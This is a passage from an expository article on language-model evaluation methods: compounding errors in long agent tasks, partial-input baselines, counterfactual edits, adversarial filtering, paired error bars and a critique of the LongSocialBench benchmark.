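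All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, the share of runs without a mistake would fall below 50% at step 69. For Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, it fell below 50% within 15 steps. Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on, so errors adding up at a constant rate explain only part of the decline.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied how many were wrong, and compared accuracy at turn 100. The length and format of the history stayed the same, so any difference had to come from the errors in it. With a fully correct history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong answers rose, even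 these models became less accurate.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why. Most leading models now reason before answering, so the effect may matter less than it did in 2025.

The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled this effect. But a failed run can't show what the agent would have done with a clean history. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured one such effect directly in small models, which became more likely to repeat a tool call after it failed. The wording of the failed call in the transcript accounted for 83% of the increase.

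### Mistakes in the code

A coding agent's history also includes the code it has changed. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, tested the effect of that code with 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects. Nearly all the chains have three bugs, which involve overlapping parts of the code. Seven models attempted every bug under three conditions:

- with repaired code, which contains the official fixes for all earlier bugs
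- with the agent's own code, as its earlier attempts left it, and a new conversation for each bug
- with the agent's own code and the conversation from the earlier bugs

Average accuracy per bug was 58.9% with repaired code, 36.5% with the agent's own code and 36.9% when the agent also kept the conversation.

Ordinary errors adding up would not produce this drop, because these figures are averages over single bugs, and if the bugs were independent, failing one would not affect the next. Longer context doesn't explain the drop either. When the agents kept their full transcript for each bug, the largest context in a chain averaged about 48,000 tokens whether they worked from repaired code or their own. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the code's state.

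The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed at each position in the chain by two of the models.

| Model and condition | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, repaired code | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.5, own code | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |
| GPT-5.5, own code and conversation | 61.9 | 44.7 | 37.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, repaired code | 60.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, own code | 60.0 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
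| Claude Opus 4.7, own code and conversation | 60.5 | 39.0 | 25.0 |

The later bugs were easier than the first when the earlier ones had already been fixed, so harder steps can't explain the decline. In one chain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a script that reproduced the second bug but fixed nothing. It then failed on the third bug, which it had fixed when the code included the repair for the second.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's appendix breaks the results down by source dataset, and the gaps between starting from repaired code and starting from the agent's own code are only 2 to 10 points. No weighting of those datasets can produce the headline gap of 22 points. Jin and colleagues also report that, of 663 later failures, agents had solved 318 when they started from repaired code, and they attribute those 318 failures to the chain. Some of them must be due to chance, because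 if an agent had a 60% chance of fixing a bug from either version of the code, 60% of its failures would turn into successes on a second try.

By contrast, the success rate for whole chains fell only slightly. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when each bug started from repaired code, and in 17.0% when they built on their own code. Treating the 20.0% as the prediction gives a residual of about 0.16 nats. Most of the damage from building on their own code therefore occurred in chains where an earlier fix had failed. Those chains already count as failures, so further damage can't lower the success rate. An agent whose mistakes ruin all its later work can have the same residual as one whose mistakes don't affect later fixes, and only the accuracy per bug would distinguish them.

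### Continuous development

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used larger pieces of work. It divided the histories of seven software projects into 98 milestones, each requiring 570 lines of code on average. Agents scored about 80% or more when each milestone started from the official code. When agents built on their own work in one continuous session, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 38.03%. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

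The 80% scores aren't success rates, so they can't be multiplied to predict a full run. Each score combines recall, the share of required tests that the agent made pass, with precision, which falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass. An agent that makes eight of ten required tests pass and breaks two others scores 81% without completing the milestone. In continuous work, Gemini 3 Pro completed the largest share of milestones, 13.37%.

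The high scores on separate milestones are also partly by design. Annotators revised the specifications after trial runs until strong agents typically scored 80–90%. This makes the comparison fairer, since the milestones are clearly solvable, but these scores don't measure how well agents do on ordinary requests.

This comparison isolates the cause less well than ChainSWE's does, because the code and the conversation change together. The two parts of the score still hint at the cause. Over a project, the agents added new features at a nearly steady rate, while the tests they had broken accumulated. If the growing conversation had simply made them worse at programming, they should have added features more slowly too.

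### Cleaning up the transcript alone

It was easy to give a model a clean history in the running-total task because nothing existed outside the transcript. When an agent has changed a file or a database, correcting only the transcript makes the transcript false. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with 319 saved states in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, and the researchers measured the share of the next few entries that were right at the end.

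A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the right value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. Rewriting the transcript as if the agent had entered the right value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, even though it too revealed that value. The rewritten transcript may have led the new agent to treat the entry as finished, but the two edits also differ in other ways, including who appears to be speaking, so the reason is unclear. The experiment does show that a clean transcript is not a neutral control while the error remains in the files.

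### Objections to multiplying stages

The stages may not fit together. An agent's first repair might store dates as text, which works, while the official repair stores them as numbers. If the second repair is then tested from a checkpoint based on the official code, the test measures success in a situation the agent would never have reached by itself. Peng and colleagues recommend simulating the possible paths when a task has several valid solutions. They also accept that two reasonable ways of dividing a task could give residuals with opposite signs, and they would then draw no conclusion.

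Multiplying also assumes that one failed stage ruins the task, but agents can recover. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, annotated 1,403 errors that agents made on computer and web tasks. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps, although on the web tasks they corrected only 66 of 201. A checkpoint test includes corrections made within a stage but misses later ones, as when an agent notices during the third repair that the first was wrong. If the agent in the four-repair example later corrected half of its failed repairs, each repair would succeed 90% of the time, and the agent should complete 66% of full runs. An observed rate of 41% would then give a residual of zero even though the agent completed fewer runs than it should have.

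A clean checkpoint also gives the agent information. An agent that starts at the stage "change the data model" learns that the data model needs changing, which it would have to find out in a full run. In ChainSWE, the repaired code includes the official fixes and their tests, which may show the agent how the project's developers solve such problems. This help could explain some of the gap between an agent's performance on repaired code and on its own code. Peng and colleagues suggest running each stage both with its own goal and with only the overall goal.

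Even a large, reliable residual doesn't show why an agent failed. The agent may have been distracted by a long transcript, damaged the code, planned badly or run out of budget. Peng and colleagues cite SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long software tasks, in which none of the 71 runs where the agent summarized its context midway succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. The summaries may have lost important details, or agents that were already struggling may have needed them more often. Switching summaries on or off at random, with everything else unchanged, would distinguish between these explanations.

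### Carrying information from stage to stage

High success on separate stages doesn't show that an agent can carry information between them, because each checkpoint supplies what the earlier stages should have produced. Suppose a customer mentions at the start that an old file format must keep working until next year. The fourth repair requires removing unused code, and the code for the old format looks unused. The agent doesn't have to remember the customer's request through the first three repairs if the checkpoint includes it, and can't know about the request if the checkpoint leaves it out.

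When each repair is tested separately with the request included, the agent might succeed 95% of the time, which predicts an 81% success rate for the full run. If it forgets the request in half of its full runs, it will complete only about 41% of them, a residual of 0.69 nats. A benchmark that tested the repairs only separately would miss this forgetting.

A residual near zero also doesn't prove that the agent remembers anything, since the task may not require memory. Sinha and colleagues found that a model did better on the running total when it saw only its most recent turns, which could work only because the latest total already included everything before it. In ChainSWE, keeping the earlier conversation made little difference for six of the seven models, probably because the code contained most of what they needed. Agents that perform just as well with short notes may likewise be doing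 tasks that require little of the missing history.

A counterfactual edit can test memory more directly. The designer changes the customer's first message to allow dropping the old format, but leaves the code and the instructions for the fourth repair unchanged. An agent that uses the message should keep the old code in the original version and remove it in the edited one.

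## What do passed and failed checks leave unproved?

Some checks mislead because they are badly designed, as when a distractor makes a question ambiguous, but even a well-designed check can mislead if people conclude too much from it. For example, a low score when the model isn't given the text rules out fewer shortcuts than it seems to.

### A failed baseline doesn't clear the dataset

The no-text baseline is a partial-input baseline, a test in which a model sees only part of its normal input. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed how a dataset can pass such tests and still be trivial. They used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Given a premise such as "Animals are running", the model decides whether a hypothesis such as "Animals are outdoors" follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

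They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Together, the two words reveal the label:

| Label | Code words in premise and hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | A and B, C and D, E and F |
| Contradiction | A and F, C and B, E and D |
| Neutral | A and D, C and F, E and B |

The code word A in the premise occurs once with each label, and so does the code word B in the hypothesis. A model that sees only one sentence therefore can't use its code word to predict the label, but a model that sees both can look up the label from the pair of code words and score 100% without understanding either sentence.

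Something similar could happen with questions about novels. Suppose the right option is always the character whose name occurs most often in the book. A model without the book can't count the names, so it scores at chance. With the book, it can get every answer by counting. Swapping Pell's and Garrow's injuries would expose this shortcut, because the swap hardly changes the counts.

Feng and colleagues also found shortcuts of this kind in the unaltered SNLI. A classifier based on the language model BERT scored 88.28% with both the premise and the hypothesis, and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%. The hypothesis-only model had failed on 29.9% of the examples, which researchers would normally call "hard". The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of those examples.

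In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the added word is "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children in the training data smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues treat all such gains as artifacts because the extra word looks useless to people. That judgment is too strong for another of their examples, in which the word "train" helps the model decide that a boy is playing with toys. But the model's answer there is still a guess based on one word, and the hypothesis-only baseline could not have revealed that.

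A baseline can also score low because the model is bad at using the clues it sees. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B on only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The model scored 23% when it was only prompted and 41% after it was trained to pick the right option without the question. The options evidently contained more clues than the prompted model had used. Models that have never trained on such questions may not use those clues either, but a low prompted score doesn't show that the clues are absent.

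### A successful baseline doesn't show that a model ignores the text

When a hypothesis-only model scores 70% and a model with both sentences scores 91%, the 21-point difference is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often the second model uses the premise. That model might use the premise on every example, including those it could have guessed without it.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on RoBERTa, another language model of BERT's generation, which had nearly the same two scores on SNLI. They picked examples that were easy to get right from the hypothesis alone or from simple word patterns, then edited the premise by hand to change the correct label. In one premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the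 edited version, the ox carries her across the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true.

A model that relied on the hypothesis would mostly have kept its old answers and been wrong. On 300 edited SNLI examples, RoBERTa scored 76–90% for five of the six possible label changes. It scored only 42% for changes from neutral to entailment, although the paper's text says accuracy was consistently above 70%. Each figure comes from 50 examples, so the true rate for that change could be anywhere from about 28% to 56%. On another 300 examples from a related task with two labels, RoBERTa scored 75–76%. It clearly used the context much of the time, but its scores were well below its 91% on ordinary SNLI examples. The old cues may still have influenced it, or the edited examples may have been harder.

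Editing by hand limits how many examples and datasets a researcher can test. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the editing by replacing each premise with one from a randomly chosen example. The correct label for two unrelated sentences is normally "neutral", so they counted how often a model changed its answer when it had first answered "entailment" or "contradiction".

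On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, twelve models changed 47–82% of their answers, so some often kept an answer after the swap removed the premise that supported it. On SQuAD 2.0, where the swap paired a question with an unrelated paragraph, the models changed about 98–99% of their answers. Yet both datasets had strong partial-input baselines. The best one on SQuAD 2.0 scored 98.5% from the question alone. That score is suspiciously high for answers that are phrases from an unseen paragraph, but the swap results don't depend on it.

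A model's accuracy can rise even as it uses the premise less. As Elazar and colleagues put more worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy on MNLI improved, but the share of answers it changed after a swap fell from 93% to 62%.

Passing the swap test proves less than passing a test that uses a careful edit. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would detect most random swaps. Training T5-large on swapped pairs raised its attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7% and left its ordinary accuracy at 89.3%. The model may have learned to make better use of the premises, or only to recognise unrelated pairs. Similarly, if we replaced the novel about the burned ledgers with a different book, a model could detect the change because nobody called Pell appears in it. A careful edit, such as swapping two characters' injuries, is harder to detect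 this way.

The swapped version also needs a clear right answer. Elazar and colleagues excluded SNLI because only 70% of the random pairs they inspected were actually neutral. SNLI's premises are image captions, and two captions about "a man" can seem to describe the same man and so contradict each other.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, asked whether cues in the answer options decide which models rank highest. They found pairs of questions that could share the same two options but had different correct answers, such as "the sun" for one and "the rain" for the other. A model that picks the same option for both questions gets exactly one right.

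They ranked 12 models on 820 such questions and on the original benchmark, where many of the models could beat chance from the options alone. The two rankings had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the prompt, so only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order. Option cues therefore did not determine the ranking, but they could still have raised every model's score on the original benchmark by a similar amount.

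These findings are compatible with those of Feng and colleagues because a no-text baseline measures how many questions can be answered without the text, whereas editing the text tests whether a model relies on it. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions about novels correctly with the books and 50 without them. The first follows the book whenever it has it. The second answers 50 questions from memory and uses the book for another 30. If a designer edits the books so that all the answers change, the first model might still get 80 right, but the second would get about 30, even though their no-text baselines are identical.

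A model that succeeds without seeing the question may still be reasoning. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models sometimes infer the missing question and then answer it. A designer who wants to test reading would still need to prevent this.

### A lower score may be a reaction to strange text

A model's score may drop after researchers delete or shuffle text because the text no longer contains information the model needs, or because the altered text is unlike its training text, as with Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTM.

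O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, separated the two effects by training a new model on each kind of altered text, so that it was no longer unfamiliar. They altered 512 tokens of earlier context in Wikipedia articles and measured how well each model predicted the text that followed. Their measure can be written as

Share of information removed = (loss with altered text − loss with normal text) / (loss without the text − loss with normal text)

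Suppose the loss is 3.000 nats without the earlier text, 2.960 with it, and 2.968 when only its nouns remain. Deleting the other words then removes 20% of the benefit (0.008 / 0.040). Like the recovered share, this ratio is unreliable when the denominator is close to zero.

For the 256 tokens right after the altered text, deleting everything but the nouns removed 20% of the benefit. Keeping both nouns and verbs reduced the loss to 13%. O'Connor and Andreas also applied the same deletions only at test time, to a model trained on normal text. This caused large drops, mostly because the input was unfamiliar to the model.

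Some alterations did destroy information. Shuffling all the words removed 41% of the benefit of the extra context for the first 256 tokens and 84% for the next 256. These are large shares of a small benefit, since the extra context lowered perplexity by only about 4%.

Training a new model for each alteration is expensive, and outside researchers can't do it with commercial models. It also measures what a model could learn to use, which may differ from what an existing model uses. Designers who test existing models therefore need alterations that leave the input looking normal.

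Researchers dispute the effect of context length. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Yufeng Du and others masked all the filler between the evidence and the question so that models could not attend to it. Scores still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 masked tokens, and they concluded that length hurts performance even without distraction.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) compared masked filler with the same filler left visible. In a retrieval test with 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 96–99% with three kinds of neutral filler visible and 48–54% with them masked. Length alone would not explain why masking the filler lowered accuracy. A likelier cause is that masking leaves a long gap between the positions of the visible tokens, a kind of gap the model never encounters in training.

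The effect of length hasn't been fully explained away, however. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% when the filler was neutral text, 53.9% when that text was masked and 36.0% when the filler was blank space. The paper didn't test visible filler on MMLU at greater lengths, so it's unclear how much of the larger drops at those lengths came from the gap in positions.

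Neutral text of equal length is therefore a better replacement than masked text or blank space, but replacing a passage can still disturb the rest of a book. If we replace the workshop scene, later references to Garrow's limp no longer make sense. To measure this effect, the designer can also replace an equally long scene that isn't needed to answer the question. Tao and colleagues similarly deleted unnecessary text as a control.

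Suppose accuracy is 80% with the original novels, 52% with the needed scenes replaced and 76% with unneeded scenes replaced. The loss of the needed scenes then accounts for about 24 of the 28 lost points, and the other four probably come from the editing. Using several replacement passages would reduce the effect of an accidental clue in any one of them.

When deleting a word raises a model's accuracy, the change is harder to attribute to strange input than a fall in accuracy would be. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that removing a single word that a person would consider unimportant could greatly raise or lower GPT-5.2's accuracy on a question. For one question that the model usually got wrong, many of these deletions raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. The paper interprets this as reliance on superficial patterns. That is plausible, but the results come from selected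 questions on which the model's performance was marginal, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### Filtering against one model

Deleting the questions that are easy for one model may leave questions that are hard mainly for that model and similar ones, as with LAMBADA's first filter.

An early example is SWAG, a 2018 test of common sense whose designers chose wrong answers that a group of simple classifiers could not tell from the right ones. Feng and colleagues describe how BERT, a much stronger model that saw the full input, then solved the test easily. A successor called HellaSwag used stronger models to choose the wrong answers, and other researchers later released GoldenSwag, a subset meant to have fewer flaws. But when Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer from the options alone, without the question, it scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

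Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, applied the same filtering method with each of 18 models. The method trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the examples, removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats. When they filtered MNLI with the strongest model, no model scored above 45% on the remaining examples. Most had scored 80–90% before filtering, and guessing would give about 33%.

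The ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. A model usually fell several places when the researchers used it as the filter, because the filtered set was then unfairly hard for it. Some of the other changes were probably noise, because the scores were so close together after filtering.

Stronger filters also kept more examples on which human annotators disagreed. Such examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and a model's failure doesn't show which. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a very hard set of questions from many subjects, has a similar problem. Its reviewer instructions required discarding any exact-match question that a model got right, so questions with wrong official answers are more likely to survive, as in SagaScale.

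*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible official answers. Those questions weren't a random sample of the exam, but *HLE-Verified* (2026) found that models scored 7–10 points higher on a checked and repaired version of the whole exam.

A recent legal benchmark shows that stronger models can still guess answers from the options alone after a weaker model has been used to filter the questions. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the four options for each question, in eight random orders. Ovcharov removed a question if the model picked the right option at least five times, which would happen by chance 2.7% of the time. Other models then tried to answer the remaining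 8,128 questions in the same way.

The last column of the table shows the score that each model would get just from its preferences for certain option positions.

| Model | Score from options alone | Score expected from position preference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% |
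| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B beat chance because it answered "A" on 92% of the questions, but GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly recognised many of the right answers. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one says "various" instead of "minor". A model that has learned the law can spot the genuine wording without seeing the question. Memorising the published exam could also help, but when Ovcharov tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for this, they were no more likely to answer correctly from the options alone on questions they seemed to have memorised.

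Placing the right answer in each of the four positions in turn also removes the effect of position preferences. If a model ignores the content of the options, its four accuracies must add up to 100%, because they are the rates at which it picks each position. On 400 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy ranged from 12% with the right answer first to 65% with it last. The four accuracies added up to 143%, so the model was using the content despite its strong preference for the last position.

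These results matter less for questions whose options contain little information. Ovcharov found no such leak in LEXam, another legal benchmark, whose options are references such as "i and iii". Bare surnames like Pell and Garrow also give a model few clues to the answer, unless it has memorized the book.

Filtering with several models helps with some of these problems. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses a majority vote of three models because each model's results are noisy. But a question that only the strongest model can answer by a shortcut would still pass the vote. It may be better to keep the full set and report scores separately for the questions that each baseline can answer. Designers should also avoid citing the filter model's low score as evidence of difficulty. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), for example, revised its tasks until two Gemini models scored below 70%, so those models' low scores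 partly result from the design.

### How large a difference could be noise?

Suppose a model answers 300 questions with and without the full text. It gets 40 right only with the full text and 25 right only without it. On the other 235, it is either right both times or wrong both times. The full text therefore raises accuracy by (40 − 25) / 300, or 5 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the differences on individual questions. Let dᵢ be 1 if the model is right only with the text, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. With d̄ as the average of these n differences, the standard error is

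SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

The sum is 65 − 300 × 0.05², or 64.25. Dividing by 300 × 299 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0268, or about 2.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, from about −0.2 to 10.2 points.

The data are therefore compatible with the text adding nothing and with it adding ten points. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the model doesn't use the text. If the true gap is 5 points and the answers split in the same proportions, a designer would need about 670 questions for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. A small test can also easily miss a real drop in a robustness condition.

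Comparing the two overall scores as if they came from different questions would discard information. If the model got 180 questions right both times, its scores would be 73.3% and 68.3%, and the unpaired interval for the difference would be about −2.3 to 12.3 points. The paired interval is narrower because questions that are easy with the text are often easy without it.

Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, which is doubtful when many of them concern the same book. A model that has memorised a novel may do well on all the questions about it without seeing the text. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

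If the 300 questions come from ten novels, with 30 questions each, and the differences within a novel have a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9, times as large. The interval widens to about −5.4 to 15.4 points, which is still somewhat too narrow because ten novels are too few for the usual approximation to work well. Adding questions about new books would help more than adding questions about the same ones. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles such data by resampling whole groups of questions, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach to more than two models.

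Running many checks also makes false positives more likely. If 20 independent checks have no real effect, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Holm's method is one correction available in evalci. It requires the smallest of the 20 p-values to be below 0.05 / 20, the next below 0.05 / 19, and so on, stopping at the first that misses its threshold.

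Selecting questions by their results also exaggerates effects. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) examined repeated trials of tasks with and without extra help, called skills. In the cases selected because the help seemed to do harm, the average loss was 56.2 points. In other trials of the same cases, which were not used for the selection, the average loss was 9.9 points. The 95% interval for that second figure was 2.7 to 16.8 points, so some of the harm was real.

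Keeping only the questions that pass a noisy deletion test inflates results in the same way. To estimate how much those questions depend on the deleted passage, the designer has to rerun the model on them with and without the passage.

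## What does a full set of checks show about one benchmark?

LongSocialBench is a good example of the checks used together, because Liu and colleagues ran many of them on it before publishing it in October 2026. It has 1,462 four-option questions about 94 complete discussions from Hacker News, Stack Exchange and Reddit's r/ChangeMyView. The median discussion is about 73,000 tokens long, and discussions average more than 600 comments. The model receives the whole thread, including a record of which comment each reply answers.

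Some questions ask what a single comment is doing, or how a reply relates to the comment above it. Others ask how a group of replies divides, where a long exchange changes direction, how one participant behaves across the thread, or how branches differ. In a thread about a redesign of Apple's macOS, for example, one commenter proposes crowdfunding a billboard to criticise it. The question asks how many of the ten direct replies endorse the idea, push back or change the subject. The right answer is 5–3–2, and the wrong options are 6–2–2, 3–5–2 and 4–4–2.

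### How contributors wrote the questions

Twenty contributors wrote the questions and recorded the correct option for each, the rule for choosing it and the comments that supported it. The thread alone had to support exactly one option. A question could identify the part of the thread it was about, but it couldn't quote comments, name users or repeat distinctive phrases from the evidence. If a question asked for a count or a comparison, one prominent comment couldn't be enough to answer it.

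The wrong options had to be as specific as the right one and similarly worded. Each had to match a mistake a reader might make, such as counting replies in the wrong branch, applying the rule too loosely or picking a comment because it shares words with the question. Contributors also searched the web for distinctive phrases, and rewrote or dropped any question whose answer they could find there.

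A second contributor then used the thread to answer each question and agreed with the author on 1,419 of 1,553. A third contributor reviewed the 134 disagreements, which led to the removal of 91 questions. In a later audit of 100 released questions, two needed minor rewording and none had a wrong answer.

But the second contributor always had the thread, so this step could not catch a question that gives away its own answer. Two of the six examples in the paper seem to do that. In one, a commenter reports that the small software companies they know find paid search less and less profitable. The question asks which reply offers the same kind of evidence but reaches the opposite conclusion. The options describe these replies:

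- one about the writer's own decline and shrinking budget
- one asking what the commenter does instead
- one about owners in other lines of business whose results have held up
- one about twenty years of running such campaigns and their rising complexity

Only the third reaches the opposite conclusion, so a reader can choose it without the thread. In the other example, the correct reply must accept a complaint about confused commenters but turn it back on the people complaining. Only one option fits, a joke about how the commenters rate their own expertise. The billboard question is much harder to guess.

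### Scores with and without the thread

The table shows the average scores of the 18 models, with the human score for comparison.

| Input | Score | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| Four options only | 31.5% | Subset |
| Title and first post, without replies | 35.4% | Subset |
| Question only | 38.0% | Subset |
| Whole thread, comments shuffled | 40.4% | Subset |
| Whole thread | 43.9% | All 1,462 |
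| Evidence location supplied | 55.0% | All 1,462 |
| Whole thread, human readers | 72.4% | 150 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the options, the wording of the question and the topic are not enough to solve the benchmark. That is right if solving it means matching people or Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 56.0% with the whole thread. It is misleading about the average model, whose margin over guessing was still 69% as large without any of the comments. Guessing would score 25%, and the average model scored 18.9 points above that with the thread and 13.0 points above it with the question alone.

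Models lose far more on other benchmarks when the text is missing. In *MGAL* (2026), the average accuracy of 12 models on questions about one long document fell from 73% to 31%. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is closer in subject and tests models on indirect and playful Chinese online comments. Its models averaged 68.7% on five-option questions with the preceding discussion and 29.6% with only the comment. Annotators had removed questions they judged answerable without context, which may explain part of the difference.

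A small loss of accuracy without the text can mean that the questions are easy to guess or that the models get little out of the text. A comparison with RACE, a set of school reading exams, helps distinguish the two. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that models lost 43% of their accuracy on RACE without the passages. They averaged about 91% with the passages, which implies roughly 52% without them. LongSocialBench is therefore harder to guess than RACE. The thread adds only 6 points mainly because the average model makes poor use of it, and the human score suggests that models could gain much more from it.

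The 38.0% figure is uncertain. According to the paper, the models saw only the question, yet the usual scoring requires a letter from A to D. Without the options, they could only guess the letter and would score about 25%. If they instead answered in their own words, 38.0% is suspiciously high. In a separate check, the models had the whole thread but no options and scored 7.6 points lower than with options, or about 36% if those questions were typical, and they would hardly do better without the thread. Most likely, the models that scored 38.0% also saw the options, which would make this an ordinary no-text baseline.

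The scoring also leaves out any reply from which a program can't extract one clear choice. This matters most when the thread is missing, because a careful model may then decline to answer. Suppose that without the thread, a model declines 40% of the questions and gets 38% of the rest right. Its score would be 38%, but it would drop to about 33% if the model had to guess on the questions it declined. The thread would then add 11 points instead of 6. The paper doesn't report how many replies were left out in each condition.

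The paper also does not say how many questions each subset contained, only that the subsets had a balanced mix of question types and sources. The score with the title and first post is a reason to be cautious about small differences. It was 2.6 points lower than the score with the question alone, although the extra information should not have made the models worse if they also had the question in that condition.

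A score of 40% to 45% on LongSocialBench is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the thread. Three of the 18 models scored below 37% with the whole thread, less than the average score with the question alone. The strongest models' scores are better evidence, but each should be compared with the same model's score without the thread, because a stronger model may also be better at guessing. The low score from the options alone suggests that they give away little, but Chandak and colleagues regard even the score of a model trained on options alone as a lower bound on how much they reveal.

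### Order, answer format and memory

Shuffling the comments lowered the average score by 3.5 points, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the organisation of the discussion matters. It probably does, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret because the two scores come from different sets of questions and a shuffled thread is unnatural text. It is also unclear whether the shuffled comments kept their reply links, in which case a model could still work out who was answering whom. Scores by question type would help, since shuffling should lower scores much more on questions about where an exchange changes direction than on questions about a single comment.

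An experiment on all 1,462 questions gives firmer evidence that much of the thread can be removed with only a small drop in scores. Liu and colleagues gave the models only the largest branches of each discussion, chosen without looking at the question. The models averaged 41.1%, about 3 points below their score with the whole thread. Many questions may concern large branches, so the selection could often have included the evidence. By contrast, models that received 20 comments picked by a search program scored 37.2%, so simple search is not a shortcut on this benchmark. The search found only a fifth of the comments that the authors cited as evidence.

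The check without options was meant to test whether the multiple-choice format affects the comparison between models. Each model wrote a short answer, which received credit if it matched the right option. The ranking of the 18 models stayed the same, with a correlation of 1.000. A single swap between adjacent models would have lowered it to 0.998. This agreement is surprising because some models are almost tied. On the full benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 51.4%, so one or two answers could reverse their order.

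The drop of 7.6 points is also smaller than we would expect if models guessed blindly when they didn't know the answer. A model that knows a quarter of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 44% with four options, but only about 25% without them. Perhaps the grading was lenient, or models can guess many of the answers because they are small numbers. Publishing the written answers with their grades would show whether either explanation is right.

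To test whether models had memorised threads, Liu and colleagues compared scores on Stack Exchange discussions from 2008 to 2018, which models could have seen in training, with scores on Hacker News discussions from early 2026. Models averaged 43.6% on the older threads and 44.9% on the newer ones. This is evidence against a large effect of memory, but it can't rule out a moderate one, because the two sites differ in more than age. Reply chains on Stack Exchange were at most two comments deep on average, compared with about 13 on Hacker News. If the Stack Exchange questions were 5 points harder, the difference in difficulty would hide a 5-point benefit from memory. Comparing old and new threads from the same site would be fairer.

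### A rough recovered share

A proper recovered share needs three scores from the same questions, according to Xia, but LongSocialBench's question-only score comes from a subset. As an illustration, the averages would give

(43.9 − 38.0) / (55.0 − 38.0) = 5.9 / 17.0 ≈ 0.35

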